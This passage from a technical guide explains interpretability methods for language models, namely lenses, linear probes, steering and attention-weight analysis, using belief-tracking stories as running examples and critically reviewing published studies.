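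Taking two readings per layer can help locate the cancellation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which investigated why models fail to count the characters in a word, took one reading before each layer's attention block and one before its feed-forward block. A fall between the first reading and the second points to attention, and a fall from the second to the next layer's first reading points to the feed-forward block.

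### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for drift. It gives each layer its own translator, a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$, which the lens applies before decoding:

$$\text{tuned}(x_i^{l}) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l x_i^{l} + b_l)$$

The tuned lens's translators were trained on ordinary text to match the model's final predictions, by minimizing the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training a full set took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens throughout and was much less biased towards particular words.

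They also tested whether the lens relied on the same information as the model. In one layer of Pythia 410M, they found the directions that most affected the tuned lens and erased them from the model's vectors. Directions with larger effects on the lens generally had larger effects on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

The objection to the tuned lens is that a translator trained to match the final answer can learn to anticipate it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) observed this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The model answers one of their questions with "red" after first identifying Mars. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, and fragments in the layers below. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model, and "Mars" appeared only at lower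 ranks.

Belrose and colleagues trained the translator to match the model's own output, so that training would not reward it for learning facts the model had not learned. This is a good safeguard, but the lens can still produce an answer several layers before the model has computed it. In a belief grid, the answer would then appear too early, which could hide the intermediate step that the researcher hoped to find.

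Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all the difference between the two lenses in the first third of the layers came from the constant $b_l$. This constant is the same for every story, so it can make the predictions look more sensible without adding any information about what Bob poured.

The choice of lens does not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 yes-or-no questions and reported no significant effect on its results. However, the check used a single random seed, and such questions don't necessarily have a hidden intermediate step. For a belief question, it seems sensible to plot both the logit-lens and tuned-lens grids, and not to rely on the tuned lens alone to identify the layer where the answer first appears.

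### The Jacobian lens and later methods

For their main analysis, Gurnee and colleagues used a new method, the Jacobian lens. It replaces the trained translator with a measurement of cause and effect. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how much each number in a later vector changes when someone slightly changes each number in an earlier one. They averaged these matrices over a thousand passages of text, over the positions in each passage, and over the effects on the same position and all later ones:

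$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{l}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{Jlens}(x_i^{l}) = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l x_i^{l})$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula becomes the ordinary logit lens.

The logit lens decodes the vector at a position as if the model were about to turn it into the next token, while the Jacobian lens also counts what the vector tends to make the model output later. This is useful for reading a story because the vector at "beer" may have little effect on the punctuation that follows but a large effect on an answer thirty words later.

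Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts where the model must compute a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break, which is close to the situation at "beer". On the multi-step questions, deleting the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as deleting those of either other lens.

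None of the six sets covers what a character believes. Gurnee and colleagues also call the logit lens very useful in practice, since it captures much of the same content in the later layers. The Jacobian lens has the same difficulty with ordering IDs, because no fixed word corresponds to "first drink in this story".

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) criticizes the averaging because each Jacobian describes small changes around one particular vector, and an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any of them. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the approximation error in Qwen3-8B grew with distance from the output. This fits the noisy readings that Gurnee and colleagues report for roughly the first third of the layers.

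Two refinements change which Jacobians go into the average. Yan and colleagues got better readings by keeping only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the strongest effects on later vectors. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J++-lens, which sorts the vectors at each layer into eight clusters and computes an average Jacobian for each. It then weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate words, so unlike the original, it requires labelled examples.

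According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the Jacobian lens is still limited to single tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) address this limit in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* with Concept Lens, which takes high-ranking first tokens such as "black", has the model complete them into candidate phrases, and compares a vector for each phrase with the vector under study.

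Concept Lens put the right phrase in the top ten 36.6 per cent of the time when it started from the Jacobian lens, in a test on 2,400 prompts with a hidden phrase across five open-weight models. Most failures occurred because the method never proposed the phrase. When Gong and colleagues added the phrase to the candidates by hand, the method ranked it in the top ten for at least 80 per cent of prompts in every model. The candidate states in a belief story are already known, so a researcher could supply "black coffee" directly.

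Ready-made lenses exist for many open-weight models, but they may not match the version under study. The available Jacobian lens for Gemma came from the base model, so *Silent Dissent* fitted a new one to the instruction-tuned model using 100 Wikipedia passages. It also left the last layer out of its comparisons, because both lenses give identical readings there.

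## Training probes where the lens shows nothing

Every lens turns a vector into words, so it can miss a property that no single word expresses, such as "the first drink in the story" or "Carla saw this happen". A probe can detect such a property if researchers train it on labelled examples.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It takes the vector $x$ at one position and layer and estimates the probability that a label is true:

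$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the vector at the same place in each, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that the probabilities match the labels. The language model does not change. If the probe then predicts the labels of new prompts, the property is linearly decodable at that place.

The logit-lens difference between "beer" and "coffee" has the same form, apart from the normalisation, but the model's unembedding fixes its $w$ in advance. In the invented three-coordinate example, where the lens showed a tie, a probe trained to predict the order would put its weight on the third coordinate and predict correctly every time.

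This flexibility can also make a probe's results misleading. If beer comes first in every training story and the labels name the drink, the probe can learn the same coordinate. It would then appear to detect the drink while detecting only the order.

### Position and labels

Because of the causal mask, the model's activations at "beer" can't depend on the visibility sentence, which comes later in the story. A probe trained to predict visibility from those activations should therefore score at chance. If it does better on new stories, the text up to "beer" predicts the label, so this probe is an easy test of the dataset.

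A probe that predicts "beer" from the last layers at the final position may have found only the word that the model is about to output. In stories where both answers are equally common, a probe is more informative if it predicts something the answer word doesn't reveal, such as whether the character saw a change.

The researcher also has to choose whether to train the probe on the residual stream or on the output of one attention head. The stream contains everything that earlier layers have added at the position. A head's output contains only what that head has collected, so a successful probe on it points to a smaller part of the model.

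### Splits and controls

A probe's test stories should differ from its training stories in more than names. CausalToM has only four templates, so a random split would put the same sentences, with different names, in both the training and test sets. Training on two of the three templates that have visibility sentences and testing on the third better tests whether the probe has learned about visibility rather than one wording.

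A probe's accuracy on its training stories is nearly useless as evidence. BigToM has 200 templates, which give at most 800 prompts in the design described below, while a vector in Llama-2-70B has 8,192 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones.

A common control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. The retrained probe should score at chance on new stories, and a higher score suggests a leak between the training and test sets. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any misleading clue. If every story with a false belief contains the word "not", the original probe can succeed by detecting "not", while the one trained on shuffled labels will still score at chance. To detect this problem, researchers need stories that vary the wording separately from the belief.

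Another control reduces the number of dimensions in the probe's input. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and the researcher keeps only the first few. If the probe is still accurate, its accuracy did not depend on having thousands of adjustable weights.

### Attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on BigToM stories. In one of them, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The prompt ends with a statement about the pitcher, and each statement has one label for the protagonist (Noor) and another for an omniscient observer, whom they call the oracle:

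| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True for Noor | True for the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

The researchers saved the output of every attention head at the last token of the prompt and trained a separate probe on each. Probes on many heads outside the first layers predicted the oracle's view accurately. The best, in layer 14, averaged 97.8 per cent accuracy over 100 random splits of the data. For the protagonist's view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing. The main text reports a group of middle-layer heads above 80 per cent, but in the repeated splits the best head averaged 78.3 per cent, and the ten best were all in layer 10.

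The best head's accuracy of 78.3 per cent suggests that the model had at least partly combined two facts, whether the statement matches the true contents and whether Noor saw the swap. Noor's label depends on the combination, so if the head's output contained the two facts only separately, a linear boundary could get at most three of the four rows of the table right, or 75 per cent. It would get every prompt right in one condition and half of them in the other. The head doesn't fit that pattern, since it scored 80.7 per cent when Noor's belief was true and 76.2 per cent when it was false.

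Zhu and colleagues also trained a four-way probe to identify the row of the table. On the best head, it reached 79.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This is weaker evidence of a represented belief, because a four-way linear probe can identify all four rows from the two separate facts. Probes with a hidden layer scored higher overall, but they have the same problem because they can combine the facts themselves.

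### Steering with the probe's direction

A probe's weights define a direction, and adding that direction to the model's activations can show whether it affects the answers. Zhu and colleagues did this in 16 heads while the model answered multiple-choice questions about what the protagonist believed. They tried the same method on DeepSeek-7B-Chat. The table gives the proportion of correct answers for true beliefs and false beliefs, and the proportion of scenarios where the model got both versions right:

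| Direction added | Mistral: true | Mistral: false | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true | DeepSeek: false | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Towards "true for the protagonist" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Away from "true for the oracle" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
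| Towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The protagonist's direction made almost no difference in Mistral, even though it came from the probes that decoded the protagonist's view. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal for the oracle's view overpowered it. The direction from the four-way probe doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs.

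However, the last row's direction points to the case where Noor missed the swap and the statement says "oat milk". Adding it could make the model treat every protagonist as having missed the change. That would raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones, as happened in both models. In DeepSeek, accuracy rose by 0.27 on false beliefs and fell by 0.10 on true ones, but the proportion of scenarios with both answers right hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of Mistral's fall on true beliefs to answers in an invalid format. Mistral did improve overall, but the experiment doesn't establish that the direction represents the content of a belief.

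The effect extends beyond these stories. The same direction raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions in ToMi, a benchmark with different story templates, from 63.8 to 71.0 per cent. It left the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, almost unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how strongly each input word affected the four-way probe's direction. The words with the largest effects described the protagonist's desire and first action, the event that changed the situation, and whether the protagonist noticed. This is a useful way to find candidate positions in the story from a probe at the last token, but the model may store the information at positions other than those words.

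### Layers and model size

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended this work to twelve Llama-2 and Pythia models. They used the same kind of story and statement, but trained one probe per layer on the residual stream at the last token.

In most models, probes could decode the oracle's view from the first layers, and even for Pythia-70M they reached 95 per cent accuracy. They could not decode the protagonist's view until the middle layers, where accuracy was about 80 per cent for Llama-2-13B and 60 per cent for Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues think the gap between the two models probably reflects training data, since Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens.

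Larger models generally did better, as did models further trained as chat assistants. The best layer gained 20.0 percentage points from this training in Llama-2-7B, 11.2 in the 13B model and 5.0 in the 70B model. The paper fits a logarithmic curve to the base Llama-2 models and a straight line to the chat versions, but three sizes of each are too few to establish either trend.

The Llama-2 probes passed both controls. Probes with shuffled labels scored at chance, and a few principal components preserved most of the accuracy. Pythia's accuracy on the protagonist's view was too low for the shuffled-label comparison to support a similar conclusion.

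In the early layers, the protagonist probes did worse than guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues found the same problem when they reproduced the earlier study. They report that Zhu and colleagues had raised every score below 50 per cent to exactly 50, and they attribute the low scores to overfitting.

Overfitting could push accuracy below chance. In the table of labels, changing only the statement, or only whether Noor sees the swap, always reverses her label. If versions of one story were in both the training and test sets, the training prompts most similar to a test prompt would have the opposite label, so a probe that relied on similar wording would be wrong more often than right. Keeping all versions of a story in the same set would remove this problem.

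Accuracy on the protagonist's view also depended on the prompt. It generally fell when Bortoletto and colleagues added ten random tokens, inserted a statement from another story, or specified that the statement referred to the end of the story. It rose when they stated the protagonist's initial belief. Probes for the oracle's view stayed at about 95 per cent or higher with the same changes. A protagonist probe trained on one prompt format may therefore not work on another.

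Bortoletto and colleagues use a steering method that needs no probe. They average the difference between the model's activations for right and wrong answers, then add this vector while the model produces its answer. With the vector added, Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions of a scenario right 91 per cent of the time, up from 47 per cent. They interpret the vector as taking another agent's perspective. But it also improved accuracy on control stories where the event changes nothing relevant, so it may partly represent a preference for correct answers.

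### A perfect probe in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

A newer result from Steele and colleagues shows that even a perfect probe score can establish little about the mechanism. Their stories give one colour as a belief and another as a fact, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They trained a linear probe on the vectors at the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict whether each came from a belief clause or a fact clause. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of clause, was 1.000 in layers 1 to 28. They kept related examples on the same side of the train-test split, and probes trained with shuffled labels scored near chance.

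This probe detected real information at the colour words, but it lay outside the small subspace there that controls the answer. Steele and colleagues swapped that subspace between prompts and found that it does not distinguish belief from reality. With only the probe, a researcher might conclude that the model separates the two at those words.

It is not surprising that the colour's vector contains this information, because words such as "believes" and "in reality" come before the colour, and one layer of attention is enough to copy a trace of them into the vector. The probe could get a perfect score from this trace alone. Steele and colleagues ran the probe on only one model, but the same shortcut would be available in any model whose attention can copy information from earlier words in this way.

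A probe can decode information that does not affect what a head copies. Suppose the vector at a colour word has two coordinates. The first is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second is 1 for a belief clause and −1 for a reality clause. A later head has a value matrix of (1, 0), so it copies only the first coordinate. A probe with weights (0, 1) would identify the clause every time, but reversing the second coordinate would not change the value the head copies.

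The second coordinate could still matter elsewhere. If the head's key matrix reads it, the coordinate affects how much attention the colour word receives, and the model could use it to find the right clause. Steele and colleagues have shown that the clause information is outside the subspace that controls the answer, but not that the model ignores it.

### When to use a probe or a lens

The lens is the better starting point when the hypothesis is about a specific word and the position is close to the output. It needs no labels, and one run of the model fills the grid.

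A probe is worth the extra work when no word names the property, or when the lens grid shows nothing in the early and middle layers. It can find a property in any direction, including one unrelated to the unembedding. But it needs labels, and enough different stories to set some aside for testing. With only one template, a high score could reflect that template's wording rather than the property.

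Training a probe is least useful when nearby words reveal the label, as with the belief and reality clauses, because the probe will then almost certainly score high. The researcher can learn more by running an interchange intervention on the same paired stories, copying the vector from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes.

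## Reading attention weights and their limits

Attention weights show which positions a head reads from, whereas lenses and probes show what a vector contains. The weights can therefore suggest which story positions the model uses once it reaches the question. They are easy to collect because the model computes them on every run, but they are also easy to over-interpret.

### Averaging weights by role

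For a belief question, the useful weights are those from the final position, from the character named in the question and from the object named in the question. A researcher can collect and compare them like this:

1. Run the model on each story and save the weights from these three positions, for every head in every layer.
2. Give each source position a role, such as first token, rules, character, object, drink asked about, other drink, visibility sentence, question word or punctuation.
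3. Average each head's weight on each role over all the stories.
4. Repeat this on paired stories that differ only in who saw what, and subtract one set of averages from the other.

Getting the attention weights can take extra code, because fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the whole table. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, recomputed the weights they needed from the saved hidden states. This took less than half as long as one run of the model.

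Averaging attention weights by role can hide what a head is doing, depending on the roles chosen. Suppose a head always attends to the last drink in the story. If half the questions are about that drink, the head's average weight will be about 0.5 on both the correct drink and the other one. A head that splits its attention evenly between the two drinks would give the same averages. Splitting the results by the order of the drinks distinguishes the two heads.

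Some roles cover several tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the weights within a span of text, while *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), a study of models that process images, averages them within each region. If each of the ten tokens in a visibility sentence has a weight of 0.02, their total is 0.20 and their mean is 0.02. A single drink token with a weight of 0.10 would look half as important as the sentence by total weight but five times as important by mean weight, so both are worth reporting.

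The causal mask also limits how each set of weights can be interpreted. In "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", "Bob" comes before "bottle", so a head at "Bob" can't yet have information about which container the question concerns. A high weight from "Bob" to "beer" therefore can't result from looking up the bottle, but a high weight from "bottle" or from the final position could.

### Comparing paired stories

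Take the question about Bob and the cup. The correct answer is "coffee" if Bob can observe Carla's actions and "unknown" if he can't. Suppose one head at the final position has these made-up weights:

| Source position | Bob can observe | Bob cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| "coffee" | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| "beer" | 0.10 | 0.04 |

"Coffee" has three times the weight of "beer" in both stories. The weight on "coffee" drops by more than half between the stories, which on its own looks like a response to what Bob saw, but the weight on "beer" drops by the same proportion.

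The logarithm of the ratio measures that preference directly, because the softmax total cancels:

$$\log\frac{a_{i,\text{coffee}}}{a_{i,\text{beer}}} = \frac{q_i\cdot(k_{\text{coffee}}-k_{\text{beer}})}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The visibility sentence comes after both drinks, so the keys at "coffee" and "beer" are identical in the two stories, provided the prompts have the same number of tokens. If the ratio changes, the query at the final position must have changed.

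The drop in the table could still matter, since a head that stops attending to the drinks when Bob has no belief might help produce "unknown". A researcher needs both the ratio and the raw weights because they measure different things.

### Choosing heads before looking at their attention

Llama-3-70B-Instruct has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads. If one irrelevant head in a hundred happened to put most of its weight on the right drink, about 51 heads would appear to track the character's belief. A researcher who browsed the attention plots and kept the convincing ones would therefore find such heads whether or not the model used them.

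The remedy is to rank the heads by something other than their attention pattern. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) first measured how much each head's output changed the logits of two competing answers. They then looked at where the strongest heads attended, averaging over 10,000 prompts with the source positions grouped by role. The first step is direct logit attribution, so it covers only the direct path from each head to the output.

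Ranking by intervention is slower but depends less on that direct path. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions from a short passage. They took 1,000 factual questions from an existing dataset and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct generate a passage for each. They then changed the answer in each passage so that the model could find the new answer only in the text. Next, they replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from a run on a corrupted passage and question. Replacing about ten heads together was enough to bring the answer's average probability below 5 per cent. On three other question datasets, removing the selected components' direct connections to the output reduced accuracy more than removing a random set did.

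Comparison with randomly chosen heads is important because removing enough heads will damage any model. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) removes the highest-ranked heads in sets of increasing size, up to half of the model's heads. It compares each result with the average for random sets of the same size and gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for that average.

For the restaurant stories, a researcher could rank heads on two of the templates with visibility sentences, decide how many to keep, and then read their attention only on the third. Random heads from the same layers would make a fair comparison, since attention patterns differ a lot between early and late layers.

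### The size of the value

A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes very little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length, or norm, of the weighted vector that each position adds to the output:

$$\lVert a_{ij}W_Ov_j\rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert W_Ov_j\rVert$$

Here is an invented head at the final position of the restaurant prompt, with all its attention on three positions:

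| Source position | Weight | Norm of $W_Ov_j$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "beer" | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |
| "coffee" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The first token has three and a half times the attention weight of "beer", but "beer" contributes nearly six times as much as the first token. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of norm 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of norm 1.

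Kobayashi and colleagues found that these differences matter in practice when they studied BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. In the head whose vectors varied most, the norms ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Earlier research had found that BERT gives very large weights to the separator token at the end of each passage, but that changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. The norms explain why, because the separator tokens with the largest weights tended to have the smallest vectors (the rank correlation between weight and norm was −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

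Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT adds shorter vectors for common words than for rare ones, while its attention weights are almost unrelated to word frequency. A plot of weights alone would therefore overstate the contribution of words like "the". In a German-to-English translation system, they matched translated words to their originals more accurately with vector norms than with weights. They did not test decoder-only models like Llama, but the formula applies to any attention head that adds up weighted values.

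The norm still leaves out direction. A contribution with norm 0.40 from "beer" might raise the logit of "beer", lower it, or affect neither drink's logit. Two contributions with norm 0.40 can also point in opposite directions and cancel. The signed contribution $c_{ij}$ from direct logit attribution helps because it measures how much each vector raises or lowers one answer's logit relative to the other's.

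### Heads that attend to a word and suppress it

Ortu and colleagues found a clear case where the direction mattered. They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could continue with "Google", from the prompt, or "Apple", from its training data. It ranked the word from the prompt higher in 96 per cent of cases.

Four heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly favoured "Google", and one head in each of layers 10 and 11 strongly favoured "Apple". All six attended mainly to "Google", even though the model could look up the real manufacturer at "iPhone". The two heads that favoured "Apple" worked mostly by lowering the logit of "Google", and they barely raised the logit of "Apple".

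To test this, the researchers multiplied the attention weight from the last position to "Google" by five in those two heads. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the true answer rose from 4 to 50 per cent. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30 to 50 per cent. So increasing attention to "Google" made the model less likely to answer "Google".

The reported effect is probably inflated, because the researchers tried four multipliers and kept the one that worked best. They also changed the attention weights after the softmax, so the weights no longer added up to 1, which never happens when the model runs normally. The models are old and the prompts simple, and newer models may distribute the computation differently. Despite these limits, any attention head can in principle suppress the word it attends to.

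In the story where John believes the cat is in the basket but it is really in the box, a head might attend strongly to "box" and lower its logit. On an attention plot, this head would seem to push the model toward the cat's real location, when it would actually help the model answer "basket".

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention while passing on little information. The usual explanation, which *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits to Xiao and colleagues, is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no position matches its query. The surplus weight then tends to go to the first token because every position can attend to it.

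*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the attention weight on the first token starts low and jumps around layer 2, where the norm of that token's vector also rises sharply. This attention sink also appears when the input is random tokens, so a high weight on the first token of a story usually doesn't reflect the story's content.

Leaving out the first token may not remove every attention sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found further sinks in the middle layers of DeepSeek-14B, at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768 of a long text. Their vectors had norms at least ten times that of an average token. Some models, including LLaMA-7B-Chat, had none of these later sinks. A restaurant story is much shorter than the texts in that study, but checking every position for an unusually large residual stream norm takes little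 effort.

In translation models, whether a token acts as an attention sink can depend more on its type than its position. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that language tags and punctuation acted as sinks in NLLB-200, and recommends keeping only content words before analysing the weights. This is riskier for a decoder-only model reading a story. The full stop after "beer" comes late enough to have collected information about Bob, the bottle and the drink, so discarding punctuation could remove a position that carries the belief. The value-weighted norm at the full stop gives some indication of whether it is safe to ignore.

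Once the sinks are known, a researcher can exclude them and rescale the remaining weights by dividing each by their sum. This makes heads easier to compare, but it exaggerates small differences. If a sink takes 0.99 of the attention, "beer" takes 0.008 and "coffee" takes 0.002, the rescaled weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The head appears to attend strongly to "beer", although almost none of its attention goes to either word. Plots of rescaled weights should also show the sink's share.

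Doing this in the analysis is better than deleting the first token from the prompt. According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), many heads that attend mainly to the beginning-of-sequence token are redundant, but removing the token itself can seriously harm a model trained to rely on it.

### Mixed information in later layers

A head in a later layer that attends to "beer" could be reading the drink, the fact that Bob poured it, or its position in the sequence, and the attention weight is the same in all three cases.

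Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to trace attention back to the original words. For each layer, it averages the weights over all heads into a matrix $A_l$. It then mixes this matrix equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the information that stays in place in the residual stream, and multiplies the results for all layers:

$$R = \tfrac12(A_L + I)\cdots\tfrac12(A_2 + I)\,\tfrac12(A_1 + I)$$

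Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, "beer" gives 0.6 of its attention to "Bob" and 0.4 to itself, while the final position attends only to itself. In the second, the final position gives 0.8 of its attention to "beer" and 0.2 to itself. Rollout averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix, so "beer" becomes 0.3 "Bob" and 0.7 "beer" in the first layer, and the final position takes 0.4 from "beer" in the second. Multiplying these weights traces 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 of the final position to "beer" and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to "Bob", even though the final position doesn't attend to "Bob" in either layer.

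Rollout only partly solves the problem, because it ignores the values and the feed-forward blocks, and its equal mixture is an assumption about how much each layer changes the residual stream. Averaging over heads also hides the few that may matter. Attention sinks shift the rollout further towards the first token. If every later position gives 0.7 of its attention to that token in each layer, only about 1 per cent of the rollout remains on other positions after ten layers. Even without these problems, rollout could show that "Bob" contributed to the vector at "beer", but not that the vector represents Bob as the person who poured it.

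### The dispute over attention as explanation

Two papers from 2019 disagreed on whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested models that read a text word by word with a recurrent network and then applied a single attention layer. The tasks included judging film reviews, diagnosing patients from hospital notes and answering questions about a passage.

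They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the words with the highest weights should also be important by other measures. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each word, and with the effect of deleting each word. The rankings agreed only weakly. The correlation with gradients was about 0.4 on film-review sentences and about 0.1 on a task of sorting messages about baseball from messages about hockey.

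In other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights after training and left the rest of the model alone. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and they often found some. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the model gave the same score. They concluded that a plot highlighting "waste" can't be taken to show why the model made its prediction.

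Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, so choosing new weights by hand, separately for each text, doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

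They ran four tests on classification tasks. In the first, they trained models with equal weights on every word. Accuracy hardly changed on two news datasets, so those tasks can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions. In the second, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights varied widely on hospital notes for patients without a diabetes diagnosis, which made some of the alternative weights found earlier look less remarkable.

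For the third test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. The fourth trained a complete model to match the original's predictions while using different attention. Such models existed, but their weights usually could not move as far from the original without affecting the predictions. The researchers then gave these alternative weights to the simpler model too. The table shows its F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1:

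| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, so they contained information about which words matter. The alternative weights did much worse on all but the anaemia task. Wiegreffe and Pinter still agreed that alternatives exist for some tasks, and warned against treating attention as the only faithful account of how a model reached its prediction.

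Neither paper tested a decoder-only language model, and some of the results don't carry over well. Many of the tasks had only two possible answers, so different combinations of words could easily produce the same one. In the restaurant story, the model has to retrieve a particular drink, so shuffling the weights of the head that retrieves it would probably do more damage. A language model also has thousands of heads, and a result about one attention layer doesn't apply to each of them.

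Jain and Wallace's explanation for the weak correlations is more relevant. They suspected that the recurrent network had mixed information from many words into each vector before the attention layer read it. When they replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film-review sentences rose from about 0.4 to 0.69. A decoder-only model mixes information again in every layer, so the problem should be worse for heads in later layers.

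Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to altered weights also applies here. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied an attention weight by five, they gave the model a value it would not normally compute. The result is good evidence of what the head does with the information at "Google", but weaker evidence of how the model reached its original answer.

### When removing a head has no effect

A head can have concentrated attention without having much effect on a model's output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) tested this in a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in the first layer had almost equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect on the output when removed.

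The second head may be unimportant, or later heads may have compensated for its absence. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses a method that prevents later heads from compensating by redirecting their attention. It records all the attention weights in one run, then holds them at those values in a second run with the head removed. In that study, the results were similar to those of ordinary removal. Later layers can still compensate in other ways, because the value vectors and feed-forward outputs can change.

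### Learning which heads to trust

More recent work asks whether attention weights can predict the effect of hiding part of the input. The simplest approach averages the weights over all heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this gave poor predictions for Phi-3.5-mini, so they learned a separate coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for head $h$ in each layer $l$. The score for a source $s$, which could be a word or a sentence, is

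$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}(s)$$

where $a_{lh}(s)$ is the total weight that the head gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the model's answer. To learn the coefficients, they hid random parts of 2,000 prompts, 32 times each, and measured how the probability of the original answer changed. This costs about 64,000 runs of the model, but the coefficients then work on new prompts without further ablations.

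On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the learned scores predicted the effects of hiding text about as well as methods that run many ablations for every prompt. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming* applies a similar idea to images, using the weights of every head to predict what happens when the model can't attend to part of a picture.

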